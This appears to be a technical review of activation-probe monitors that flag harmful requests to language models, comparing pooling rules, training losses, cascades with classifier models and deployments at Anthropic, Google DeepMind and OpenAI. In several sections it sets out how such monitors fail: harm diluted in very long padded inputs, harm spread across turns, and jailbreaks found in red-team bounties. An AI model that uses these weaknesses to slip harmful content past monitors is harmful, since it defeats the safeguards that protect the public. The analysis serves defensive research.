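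Their version of the rolling attention probe differs from the original in that it reads activations from all layers and seems to have a single head, so it could be weaker. The result still fits what Kramár and colleagues found on short security questions that only look like attacks. The ten-head probe flagged 6.71% of these with rolling pooling and 12.75% with MultiMax pooling, many times its rate on ordinary prompts.

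The low false-alarm rates on long inputs were measured on ordinary coding questions surrounded by code. Kramár and colleagues had no long version of the harmless security questions. An analyst who pastes in a collection of vulnerability reports gives the probe hundreds of thousands of tokens about attacks, so the 1.23% figure is a poor guide to how often the probe would flag that analyst.

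## How is a probe trained when only the whole text is labelled?

Whole-text labels cause the most trouble in streaming detection, where the score has to make sense at every point in an answer, including before anything harmful has appeared.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. Exchange A goes on to become harmful, so its label is 1. Exchange B stays harmless, so its label is 0. The simplest training method gives every token the label of its exchange and computes a training error, or loss, for each token's score z:

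ℓ = −ln σ(z) if the label is 1

ℓ = −ln(1 − σ(z)) if the label is 0

A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the shared opening has the same activations in both exchanges and gets the same scores. Across the two exchanges, an opening token with score z therefore adds −ln σ(z) − ln(1 − σ(z)) to the total loss. This sum is lowest at z = 0, which is a probability of 50%. If a quarter of the training texts with that opening turned harmful, the loss would be lowest at a probability of 25%.

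The 50% is correct as a forecast of how the exchange will end. But a monitor that can stop an answer has to detect whether the text so far is harmful, and at this point it isn't. The opening may also be far longer than the harmful part, and then most of the training signal comes from tokens with misleading labels.

Pooling the token scores first and computing one loss for the whole text avoids the conflict. But this does little to control individual token scores, as seen with the mean and attention probes, and a streaming monitor acts on those scores as they arrive.

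### Can the missing token labels be filled in?

Some developers try to work out which tokens are harmful. *From Judgment to Interference*, a 2025 paper on streaming content monitoring, compares three automatic methods:

1. Run the harmful answer through a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, and mark each token whose probability differs by a large margin (0.5) between them.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless by deleting words, and mark the deleted words.
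3. Mark all the content words in a harmful answer and leave out function words such as "the" and "of".

The third method worked best, although it is the crudest. It leaves the shared-opening problem largely unsolved, because harmless content words at the start of a harmful answer still get the harmful label.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) marks a token as unsafe only if the whole text is labelled unsafe and at least one of a chosen set of internal features is active on that token. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components. Some of these features also respond to safe text. Requiring an unsafe label prevents the resulting errors in safe texts, but not in harmful texts, where a feature may respond to a harmless sentence.

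Another approach leaves the token labels unknown. *Safe responses matter* (2026) treats the task as multiple instance learning, in which a label applies to a "bag" of items without showing which items justify it. Here the bag is the answer and the items are its tokens. A classifier learns attention weights over the tokens, and an extra training term helps it distinguish between tokens in the same answer. Li and Xue take their labels from an existing guard model and concentrate training on the few highest-scoring tokens. Anthropic's method applies a similar idea to the loss.

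### Anthropic's smoothed and weighted loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues make two changes to plain per-token training. First, they average the scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Each average covers M = 16 tokens, so a single token with an extreme score shifts it by only a sixteenth of the difference between that score and the mean of the other 15. A text with fewer than 16 tokens gets one average over all of them.

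Second, they compute a loss at every position from the smoothed score and weight the losses with a softmax of those scores:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(z̄ₜ)

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are, as in the softmax probe.

The table applies this to three texts with 100 smoothed scores each:

| Text | Label | Smoothed scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
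|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening, then harm | harmful | 90 at −4, 10 at 3 | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless throughout | harmless | 100 at −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with one high score | harmless | 99 at −4, 1 at 3 | 0.05 | 2.80 |

In the first text, the probe scores every position correctly, but equal weights still produce a large loss for the 90 opening positions. Softmax weights give those positions together less than 1% of the total weight, so the loss nearly disappears. In the third text, the single high score gets 92% of the weight. This suits streaming detection, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

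The weights depend on the sign of the score as well as its size. Weighting by size alone would give a score of −4 in the opening more weight than the score of 3 in the harmful part, which would bring back the original problem.

A harmful text that the probe misses completely still produces a large loss. If every token scores −4, the weights are equal and the loss is 4.02. The weights are also nearly equal at the start of training, because an untrained probe's scores are all close together. They become uneven only as the probe learns to score positions differently.

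Changing a score also changes the weights. The paper doesn't specify whether training takes this into account. If it does, training pushes the opening's scores down even in the harmful text, because raising them would move weight onto positions with a loss of 4.02, far above the text's total loss of 0.08.

### How this differs from softmax pooling

The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues also weights tokens by their scores, but it combines the scores first and then computes one loss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compute a loss at each position and then combine the losses. With a temperature of 1, softmax pooling gives the first text in the table a pooled score of 2.94 and a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.08 under the weighted loss. For the third text, the loss is 2.51 with softmax pooling and 2.80 under the weighted loss. The average of the losses is never lower than the loss of the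 average score, because the loss curve bends upwards.

These differences are small and matter less than the difference in how an operator uses the finished probe. A softmax probe scores a whole text, while the weighted loss trains each smoothed score as a separate prediction and uses the softmax weights only during training.

After training, Anthropic's probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average. The paper doesn't give the α used, but by the comparison in the previous section, an α of about 0.12 would smooth as much as a 16-token window. The researchers didn't try the moving average in training because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

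### How well did it work?

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Their training exchanges were mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A larger classifier supplied the labels as probabilities, but yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the training data didn't improve the probe.

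The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get CBRN information past the safeguards. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic grader rated the answer harmful and the probe never flagged the exchange.

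About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This differs from the miss rate because attacks that produced useless answers also count as failures. The researchers acknowledge that the figure may be too low, since an attack counts as stopped even if the alarm came after the model had already written something harmful.

The probe did better than the smaller of two separate language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so a threshold set on general conversations may still cause many false alarms for chemists or biologists.

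The researchers then tested smoothing and weighting separately. The probe with neither let the most attacks through, either change alone helped, and the two together worked best. Lengthening the window improved results up to about 16 tokens and worsened them beyond that. This is the usual trade-off in window width, so 16 tokens may not suit short requests hidden in code.

### Why training on a running maximum did worse

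Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tried two losses from Anthropic's earlier work on classifiers. The first replaces the probability at each position with the highest probability so far:

pₜ = max over s ≤ t of σ(z̄ₛ)

This resembles streaming detection, where one alarm decides the outcome for the rest of the answer. If an answer gives dangerous instructions and then ends with a polite sentence, the probe doesn't have to score that sentence as harmful.

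The running maximum doesn't solve the problem of the shared opening, because the highest score so far is still low before the harm appears. If the loss covers every position, as the formula suggests, each opening position in the first text of the table still has a loss of 4.02. The maximum also sends each position's training signal only to the highest-scoring position so far, which the researchers found sometimes makes training difficult.

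The second loss introduces the maximum gradually:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(z̄ₜ) + ω · max over s ≤ t of σ(z̄ₛ)

Here ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe starts with a signal from every position and ends with the running maximum. Probes trained with either loss miss more attacks than those trained with the smoothed, softmax-weighted loss.

### Do these losses reward technical terms?

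He et al. (April 2026) argue that softmax weights and maximums both let a few high scores determine the result, so a probe can reduce its training loss by learning to spot words such as "Ebola" instead of identifying what the user wants. In one of their examples, the probe trained with Anthropic's loss raised a false alarm when a novelist asked for help naming a fictional disease and suggested "Neo-Ebola".

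*The Illusion of Intent* gives independent evidence that probes rely heavily on vocabulary. It removed the most predictive words from its test prompts, and the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its evidence would score about 0.5. These probes ranked most harmless prompts above harmful ones, so removing the words seems to have reversed the remaining cues. The study doesn't show that a particular pooling rule causes the reliance on vocabulary.

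He and colleagues propose two changes to training. The first replaces the softmax weights with an average over the eight highest-scoring windows. The second penalizes variation in the window scores within a text, which discourages sharp peaks. They apply the penalty only to harmless texts, because scores should vary in a harmful exchange, where most tokens are ordinary and only a few carry the harmful intent. Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well made the results slightly worse.

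The number of windows matters too. Eight did better than four, and sixteen did worse, probably because the average then included windows with little evidence of harm.

These changes affect only training. He and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the moving average that the finished probe uses. Both their probe and the one trained with Anthropic's loss got steadily worse as α rose. This suggests that Kramár and colleagues' moving-average probe, which used 0.5, would have done better with a smaller value, although their probe and data were quite different.

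### How large is the improvement?

He and colleagues report that their method improved the share of harmful exchanges caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% by 35.55% over strong streaming probes. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because they describe another gain, from 65.35% to 82.15%, as 16.80%.

Those two figures are detection rates averaged over low false-alarm rates, as in the earlier comparison on biology conversations. They cover two biology test sets. One combines Anthropic's 7,000 red-team exchanges with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other contains conversations about biology, some harmful and some not. The table gives results for two of the three models, with some of the figures for biology conversations calculated from the published averages:

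| Test set | Model | Anthropic's loss | Rolling attention | Top eight windows with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team attacks and ordinary chats | Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| Red-team attacks and ordinary chats | Gemma 2 9B | 94.2% | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Biology conversations | Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 17.3% | 66.9% |
| Biology conversations | Gemma 2 9B | 46.9% | 49.2% | 74.0% |

Most of the gain comes when the harmless conversations are also about biology. Google DeepMind's rolling attention design separates attacks from ordinary chats almost as well on one model and better on the other.

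The size of the gap also depends on the model. On biology conversations, rolling attention scored 19.58% with Llama-3.1-8B but about 49% with Gemma 2. A plain softmax probe reached 73.14% with Gemma 2, less than a percentage point behind the new method. This weakens the argument that softmax weighting itself causes the reliance on technical terms.

Removing the parts one at a time shows which change mattered more. These are the averages over both biology test sets:

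| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loss | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| Anthropic's loss with penalty | 68.99% | 63.20% | 72.81% |
| Top eight windows | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
| Top eight windows with penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

Averaging the top eight windows accounts for most of the gain. The penalty adds two to four points under either method, and about one point to the rolling attention probe.

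The new method gained much less on chemical weapons. He and colleagues write that it beat Anthropic's loss by 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points on the three models, but the gains in their tables are 2.8, 2.8 and 1.7. For Llama, the 2.8-point gain is about as large as the standard deviation of the new method's result, 2.6 points. Changing which activations the probe reads made a bigger difference. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, but reading the output of the model's feed-forward blocks instead raised the score by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 points.

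The advantage disappears on general high-stakes conversations. He and colleagues report that their method trails the best older probe by at most 1.4 points, but averaging the six test sets in their table puts an attention probe 2.4 to 4.4 points ahead. With Gemma 2, even Anthropic's loss slightly outperforms the new method.

The most direct test of the argument about technical terms used 448 harmless prompts, each containing a word from a list of biological threats in an innocent context, such as a crossword clue or a translation. Every probe did worse on these prompts. The new method's AUROC was higher than that of Anthropic's loss, by 1.53 points with Llama and 2.66 points with Qwen, but another method scored higher than both on each model. A fine-tuned language model also got worse, so the problem isn't specific to probes. The new method also failed on questions about how to win *Plague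 Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease.

### Eight windows can hold the same evidence

He and colleagues describe their method as requiring several pieces of evidence, but the windows overlap because one ends at every token. Eight neighbouring windows of 16 tokens cover only 23 tokens, and all eight contain the middle nine.

Suppose one token in a harmless text scores 40 and every other token scores −2. Each of the 16 windows that contain it averages 0.63, so the average of the top eight equals the maximum. A technical term of up to nine tokens can raise all eight windows in the same way.

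Short harmful requests lose little for the same reason. If a ten-token request scores 6 per token and the surrounding text scores −2 per token, the best window averages 3 and the top eight windows together average 2.94.

Windows that don't overlap would require evidence spread over 128 tokens. This would reduce the effect of a single term, but a 50-token request would fill only three of the eight windows, and its pooled score would fall from 6 to 1.1. The published gains must therefore come from something other than a strict requirement for separate evidence. The new loss may help by changing which weights the probe learns, since it spreads the training signal evenly over eight windows instead of favouring the highest-scoring one. He et al. don't test this against a version with windows that don't overlap.

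### Would these methods work on very long inputs?

Both papers used much shorter texts than the near-maximum-length prompts in the Google DeepMind tests. Anthropic's test exchanges had at most 20,000 tokens, and the CBRN exchanges of He and colleagues averaged about 3,000. Neither paper reports results by length, and there appears to be no published test of either loss on inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

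A probe trained on short texts could go wrong on long ones because, as with other sliding windows, a longer harmless text has more chances to produce a high average. Training with the top eight windows doesn't remove this effect, because eight is fixed while the number of windows grows with the text.

A rough calculation shows how little a fixed number helps. Suppose that harmless window averages vary independently around −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is what 16 independent scores with a standard deviation of 2 would give:

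| Length (tokens) | Highest window | Average of top eight windows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 900,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The average of the top eight window scores is lower than the maximum at both lengths, but it rises by about as much. Overlap between windows changes the exact numbers but does not stop the rise. Averaging a fixed share of the windows would stop it, but would bring back dilution. Eight windows in 3,000 is the same share as 2,400 in 900,000, and a 50-token request completely fills only 35 of those 2,400.

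The second problem appears if developers add long texts to the training data. The softmax weights in Anthropic's loss must add up to 1, so a long harmless opening can take weight away from a short harmful part, much as it does in an attention probe. With the earlier scores of −4 for the opening and 3 for ten harmful positions:

| Number of positions | Weight on the opening | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.08 |
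| 20,000 | 65% | 2.61 |
| 900,000 | 99% | 3.97 |

At 900,000 positions, the loss is nearly as large as if the probe had missed the harmful part completely, and most of it comes from correctly scored harmless text. Training would then raise the opening's scores, which the weights are meant to prevent. A lower temperature or a wider gap between the two groups of scores would help. Averaging the top eight windows avoids this particular problem, because the opening doesn't affect the loss once eight windows in the harmful part score higher.

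Training on long harmless texts would help under both methods. The highest-scoring windows dominate the loss, so one long document would train the probe on the kind of high scores that short documents rarely contain.

Such training might not need stored activations, which Kramár and colleagues had to move on and off their chips. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it better to rerun the language model during training and use the activations immediately, because moving stored ones took far longer than recomputing them. They could also train several probes at once on the same activations, so each pass over a long prompt could be used for many copies or designs. They don't report trying this with prompts near a million tokens, where each pass through the language model takes a lot of compute.

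## What have developers put into production?

Anthropic has published the design, cost and refusal rate of a system that runs a probe on live traffic. Google DeepMind has said much less about the probes used in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they don't name the pooling rule that Google deployed.

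Kramár and colleagues call the rolling attention probe their "selected probe" because they selected it for further experiments. They don't say that it is the one running in Gemini, and they give no refusal rate for live traffic. Their error rates are therefore evidence about candidate designs, and the deployed system could do better or worse.

### Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5:

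1. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate language-model classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two logits into a final score, which decides whether it refuses the request:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say only that this system's probe is linear. It presumably also reads all layers and smooths its scores with an exponential moving average, like the probe in their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. They don't publish the thresholds for escalation or refusal.

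The final decision still uses the probe's score because it adds information. On Anthropic's 7,000 red-team exchanges, averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone or averaging the scores of two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers tuned the weights on the test set, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

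They then ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score would have led to a refusal for 0.05%. The paper compares four systems, with computation relative to Anthropic's version of its previous safeguards:

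| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reported 40-fold reduction in computation compares the last system with the single exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 is about 43). In the cascade of two language models, the smaller model read everything and used about 77% of the computation, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units. The larger model read about 10% of traffic and used the other 6.4. Replacing the smaller model with a probe removes nearly all of its 21.4 units, and reducing the escalated share from 10% to 5.5% lowers the larger model's computation from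 6.4 units to 3.5, the published figure for the last system.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' paper has two abstracts with different numbers. In the one on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they report a 5.4-fold cost reduction and a 0.036% refusal rate for the cascade of two language models, which has no probe. In the one in the conference proceedings, they report the 40-fold cost reduction and 0.05% refusal rate of the system with the probe.

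Adding the probe therefore greatly reduced the compute the system needed but didn't lower the refusal rate. The paper contrasts its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, but the paper's own version of those classifiers had a rate of only 0.073%. The four rates come from traffic to different Claude models, so small differences between them mean little.

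### How strong is the red-team result?

Anthropic offered people up to $35,000 to get past the system and extract answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, the participants found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

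Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe this as the strongest robustness of the four systems, but one high-risk vulnerability is weak evidence for a ranking. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about half the time. Even at the rate of the previous safeguards, they would find at most one about 12% of the time. It is safer to conclude that the probe cut compute about eightfold without an obvious loss of robustness.

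Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper reports no equivalent test of the system with the probe. It also doesn't break down the red-team attempts, escalations or refusals by input length, so there is no public test of a padded attack several hundred thousand tokens long.

### Why a cascade suits long inputs

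At Anthropic's rates, the probe escalates 55,000 of every million exchanges to a language-model classifier, which clears 54,500 of them, or over 99%. The system refuses the remaining 500. A probe that refused requests by itself at the same threshold would refuse 110 times as many.

To refuse only 500 by itself, the probe would need a much higher threshold. Suppose that the pooled scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution, and that attacks score three standard deviations higher on average with the same spread:

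| | Probe alone | Probe in a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges above the threshold | 0.05% | 5.5% |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Attacks below the threshold | 61% | 8% |
| Harmless long inputs above the threshold, if they score one standard deviation higher | 1.1% | 27% |

Input length matters in the last row. Pooling rules that take a maximum give harmless text higher scores as the text gets longer. When the probe decides alone, this drift increases wrongful refusals of long inputs 22-fold. In a cascade, it sends five times as many long inputs to the classifier. This uses more computation, but most of those users would never notice.

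An operator can therefore choose a sensitive pooling rule for the probe and tolerate its false alarms. But if averaging dilutes an attack enough to keep the probe's score below the threshold, the exchange never reaches the classifier, and no later stage of the cascade can catch it.

Anthropic's system uses a weighted sum of the probe and classifier scores, so the classifier doesn't cancel every false alarm from the probe. If the system refuses at a final score above 0, a false alarm with a probe score of 4 needs a classifier score below −4.9 to cancel it. If a longer text raises the probe score to 6, the classifier score has to be below −7.3. The weighted sum can also catch harmful requests that the classifier misses. If the classifier misses a short request in a long document and gives it −3, a probe score of 6 still brings the final score to 1.95, and the system refuses.

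Long inputs also make the escalation rate a poor guide to cost. Suppose 1% of exchanges have 900,000 tokens and the rest have 2,000. If the probe escalates 27% of the long exchanges and 5.5% of the others, it escalates 5.7% of exchanges overall, but these contain 23% of all tokens. Anthropic's published saving matches a calculation that assumes escalated exchanges are of average length. A service with many very long inputs might save much less.

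### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a different arrangement, with two thresholds on the probe's score. Inputs below the lower threshold pass, inputs above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This saves computation on obvious attacks, but a long, harmless document gets no second check if stray scores push it above the upper threshold. The design therefore depends more on a pooling rule that stays stable as inputs get longer, and the rolling attention probe they used is fairly stable.

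According to the main text, the best version deferred 8% of inputs to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. Sending a random 8% of inputs to Flash would give an error of about 2.59%, so the gain must come from deferring the inputs whose probe scores are close to the decision threshold. Deferring more than 8% of inputs raised the error, because Flash is wrong in some cases that the probe gets right.

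According to one appendix, the same version deferred only about 3% of inputs, but another appendix repeats the 8% figure. The paper doesn't explain the difference. For a million inputs, these rates would mean 30,000 or 80,000 calls to Flash. The introduction mentions a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, but that may be a cheaper setting than the one with the lowest error.

The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain, though the cost saving is much better supported. Kramár and colleagues warn that most settings have overlapping confidence intervals, and they drew the curve of cost against error by trying thresholds on the test data. They publish no separate results for the cascade on long inputs and don't say whether Google runs such a cascade in Gemini.

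### Can a language model find the attack in a long input?

A cascade helps only if the language model still recognises an attack after reading hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues gave three Gemini models the same test prompts as the probes:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
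|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 128 of 231 long attacks. Its false alarms also fell, so it seems to flag less of everything when the input is long. Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, though the requests in the two sets were different. Length is evidently a problem for only some language-model classifiers. These include the guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested, which caught far fewer unsafe passages as the amount of harmless text grew.

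This matters for anyone building a cascade, because a small model is the natural choice for a second check that uses little compute. Flash Lite looked better than Pro on short attacks, and its weakness showed up only in the long test.

The position of the instructions may be part of the problem. Kramár and colleagues put the detection prompt before the user's text, so up to a million tokens can separate the instructions from the model's answer. They tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both false positives and false negatives, but they compared them only on short texts. Repeating the instructions after the text would be easy to try.

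The published error rates also put limits on how a simple cascade would do on long inputs. Suppose that every prompt a probe flags goes to Flash, and that Flash's verdict is final. The cascade then misses every attack that either of them misses:

| Probe | Long attacks the cascade misses | Harmless long prompts that Flash has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% to 100% | 0.5% |
| Attention, trained on short texts | 87.88% to 93.94% | 0% |
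| Linear, moving average | 6.06% to 7.79% | 13.55% |
| Rolling attention, ten heads | 6.06% to 9.09% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax, trained with maximum, 20 heads | 6.06% | 82.14% |

The ranges depend on how often the probe and Flash miss the same attacks. Wrongful refusals can't exceed Flash's 0.7% in any row, since a harmless prompt is refused only if both flag it.

The moving-average probe, which raised too many false alarms to use alone, becomes a reasonable choice here. It is the closest of the five to the probe Anthropic describes, though Anthropic's uses all layers and a different training loss. The 20-head MultiMax probe also becomes accurate, but at that escalation rate it saves almost no computation on long inputs. With Flash Lite in place of Flash, every cascade in the table would miss at least 55.41% of the long attacks.

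A window-based probe could make the language model's task easier by showing which window triggered the alarm. The system could then pass on only that part of the text, with some context around it. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails did much better when given only the unsafe passage. Neither Anthropic's paper nor Google DeepMind's describes doing this. Leaving out the rest of the input would discard any evidence there.

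### What have developers disclosed since?

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to vetted partners, described probes that monitor three kinds of cybersecurity use:

- prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms
- high-risk uses that can also be legitimate, such as writing exploits
- common and mostly harmless uses that could still cause damage, such as looking for vulnerabilities

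The probes didn't block anything in that release, because the partners were using the model for defence. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses in later general releases, and to block high-risk uses in most cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a cascade for cybersecurity much like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a trained language model, whose output is combined with the probe's to make the decision. Escalating by topic is a sensitive rule because it also flags harmless discussion of cybersecurity, which is most of it.

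A false alarm also disrupts the user's work less than it did in the earlier system. On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused. Anthropic still expects the safeguards to block some harmless work, and says they are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic weighted the training data for these safeguards towards longer-running agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse. Logs of such tasks can become very long, so this weighting may well reduce the mismatch between short training texts and long inputs. The description of the safeguards doesn't address input length directly, and it gives no token counts, pooling rule, escalation rate or error rates by length.

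OpenAI has also started to use model internals. Its earlier safeguards, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe them, first ran a fast classifier to check whether a text was about biology, and ran a more compute-intensive one only if it was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. The report doesn't describe their design or how they combine token scores.

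For GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and expanded the context its monitoring covers for high-risk users. Both changes give a monitor more text to judge at once, but OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether the activation classifiers or other parts of the system read that text. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model mentions monitoring full trajectories, including the model's written reasoning, during internal development and deployment, but doesn't link this monitoring to activation classifiers either.

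*Path to Astra* also warns users that the safeguards may wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. With a fixed threshold, a maximum or any other streaming rule would produce more false alarms on long tasks. But the warning covers monitors for unauthorised actions by the model as well as those for misuse, and OpenAI gives no rates, so the interruptions could have another cause.

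## What if the harm is spread across the input instead of sitting in one passage?

Most of the pooling rules that worked on very long inputs keep only the highest token or window score. They rely on a harmful input containing at least one short stretch that looks harmful by itself. But in a conversation that escalates over many turns, each message may go only slightly further than the one before. A harmful request can also be split into parts that are far apart in the input, none of which looks harmful alone.

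Averaging can be the better rule if the harm raises every token's score a little. Suppose that scores in a conversation of 1,000 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, and that a harmful conversation raises each of them by 1. Under any of the pooling rules, the pooled score then rises by 1. But this rise is about 16 times the standard deviation of the mean, 4 times that of the highest ten-token window, and only 1.4 times that of the highest single score.

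If the harm doesn't change the token scores at all, no pooling rule can detect it, because every rule works from those scores alone.

Several heads can help when the evidence comes in separate pieces. Suppose two messages are harmful only together, and each scores 3 on a different head and 0 on the other. MultiMax adds the two heads' maxima, so a conversation with one of these messages scores 3 and a conversation with both scores 6. A threshold of 4 separates the two cases. If a single head gave both messages a 3, the maximum would be 3 in either case.

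### Can a late token reflect the whole conversation?

However, a token's activation, and therefore its score, also depends on the text before it. By the last message of an escalating conversation, the activations may already represent where the conversation has been heading. Harm spread across the text would then be concentrated in the late activations, where max or windowed pooling could detect it.

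Earlier messages help monitors that read text. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had a language model rate an AI agent's latest action for signs of misuse. In one set of tasks, the harm became clear only over several requests. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the monitor caught 78.4% of the harmful cases when given only the current message and 94.3% when given the whole conversation.

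The extra context helped less with timing. Pramod and colleagues counted how often the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. At the best-performing threshold, this happened in 33.4% of cases without the history and 43.3% with it. Most mistimed alarms came too early. A third version of the monitor judged the intent of the whole conversation instead of the latest action. It caught slightly more cases, 95.6%, but timed only 16.6% of its first alarms correctly.

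A probe gets the history without extra computation, but its scores may not reflect it. The most relevant evidence is in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), which studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took the activation at the last token of the user's message and measured how well a single direction separated harmful conversations from benign ones. Separation was best with the full history and generally worse when they removed the earlier turns or merged the conversation into one message. It also improved from early turns to late ones, most clearly for two of the three attack methods.

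These results fit the objection, but the difference in subject matter could explain them more simply. The benign test goals included questions about the Hollywood Walk of Fame and Napoleon's invasion of Russia, while the harmful ones included breaking into servers and falsifying financial records. A longer history gives the model more text about a suspicious subject, which could be enough to improve separation.

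A better test would keep the last message fixed and change only what precedes it. The objection would be stronger if the message's token scores rose after an escalating conversation but not after an equally long, harmless conversation on the same subject. Husieva and Alvarez have a control with harmless filler, but it ends with the original harmful request instead of the attack's final message, so it doesn't make this comparison. Repeating the test with increasing amounts of harmless text between the turns would show how far back the effect reaches. In the guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested, the share of attention on an unsafe passage fell as filler grew, so an activation may retain little information about a message from 500,000 tokens earlier.

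Other findings also count against relying on late tokens. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe reading only the last token did consistently poorly on high-stakes conversations, which suggests that the last token doesn't summarise a conversation well. Taking the maximum score could still pick out a more informative token elsewhere in the last message, although a probe trained on last tokens may not be suitable for that. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts at the last token is nearly at right angles to the one for max-pooled activations. Good separation at the last token is therefore little evidence of how a max-pooled probe would perform.

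### What happened on multi-turn conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on synthetic conversations about cybersecurity. The attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become explicitly malicious over several turns. The benign conversations develop in a similar way but never become malicious. The table shows the results for both weights on misses:

| Classifier | Attacks missed, weight 5 | False alarms, weight 5 | Attacks missed, weight 1 | False alarms, weight 1 |
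|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% | 93.44% | 3.28% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% | 59.85% | 0% |
| Rolling attention, rolling pooling | 26.25% | 11.48% | 39.38% | 1.64% |
| Linear, EMA with maximum | 5.41% | 75.41% | 13.13% | 67.21% |
| MultiMax, trained with maximum | 30.50% | 3.28% | 37.45% | 3.28% |
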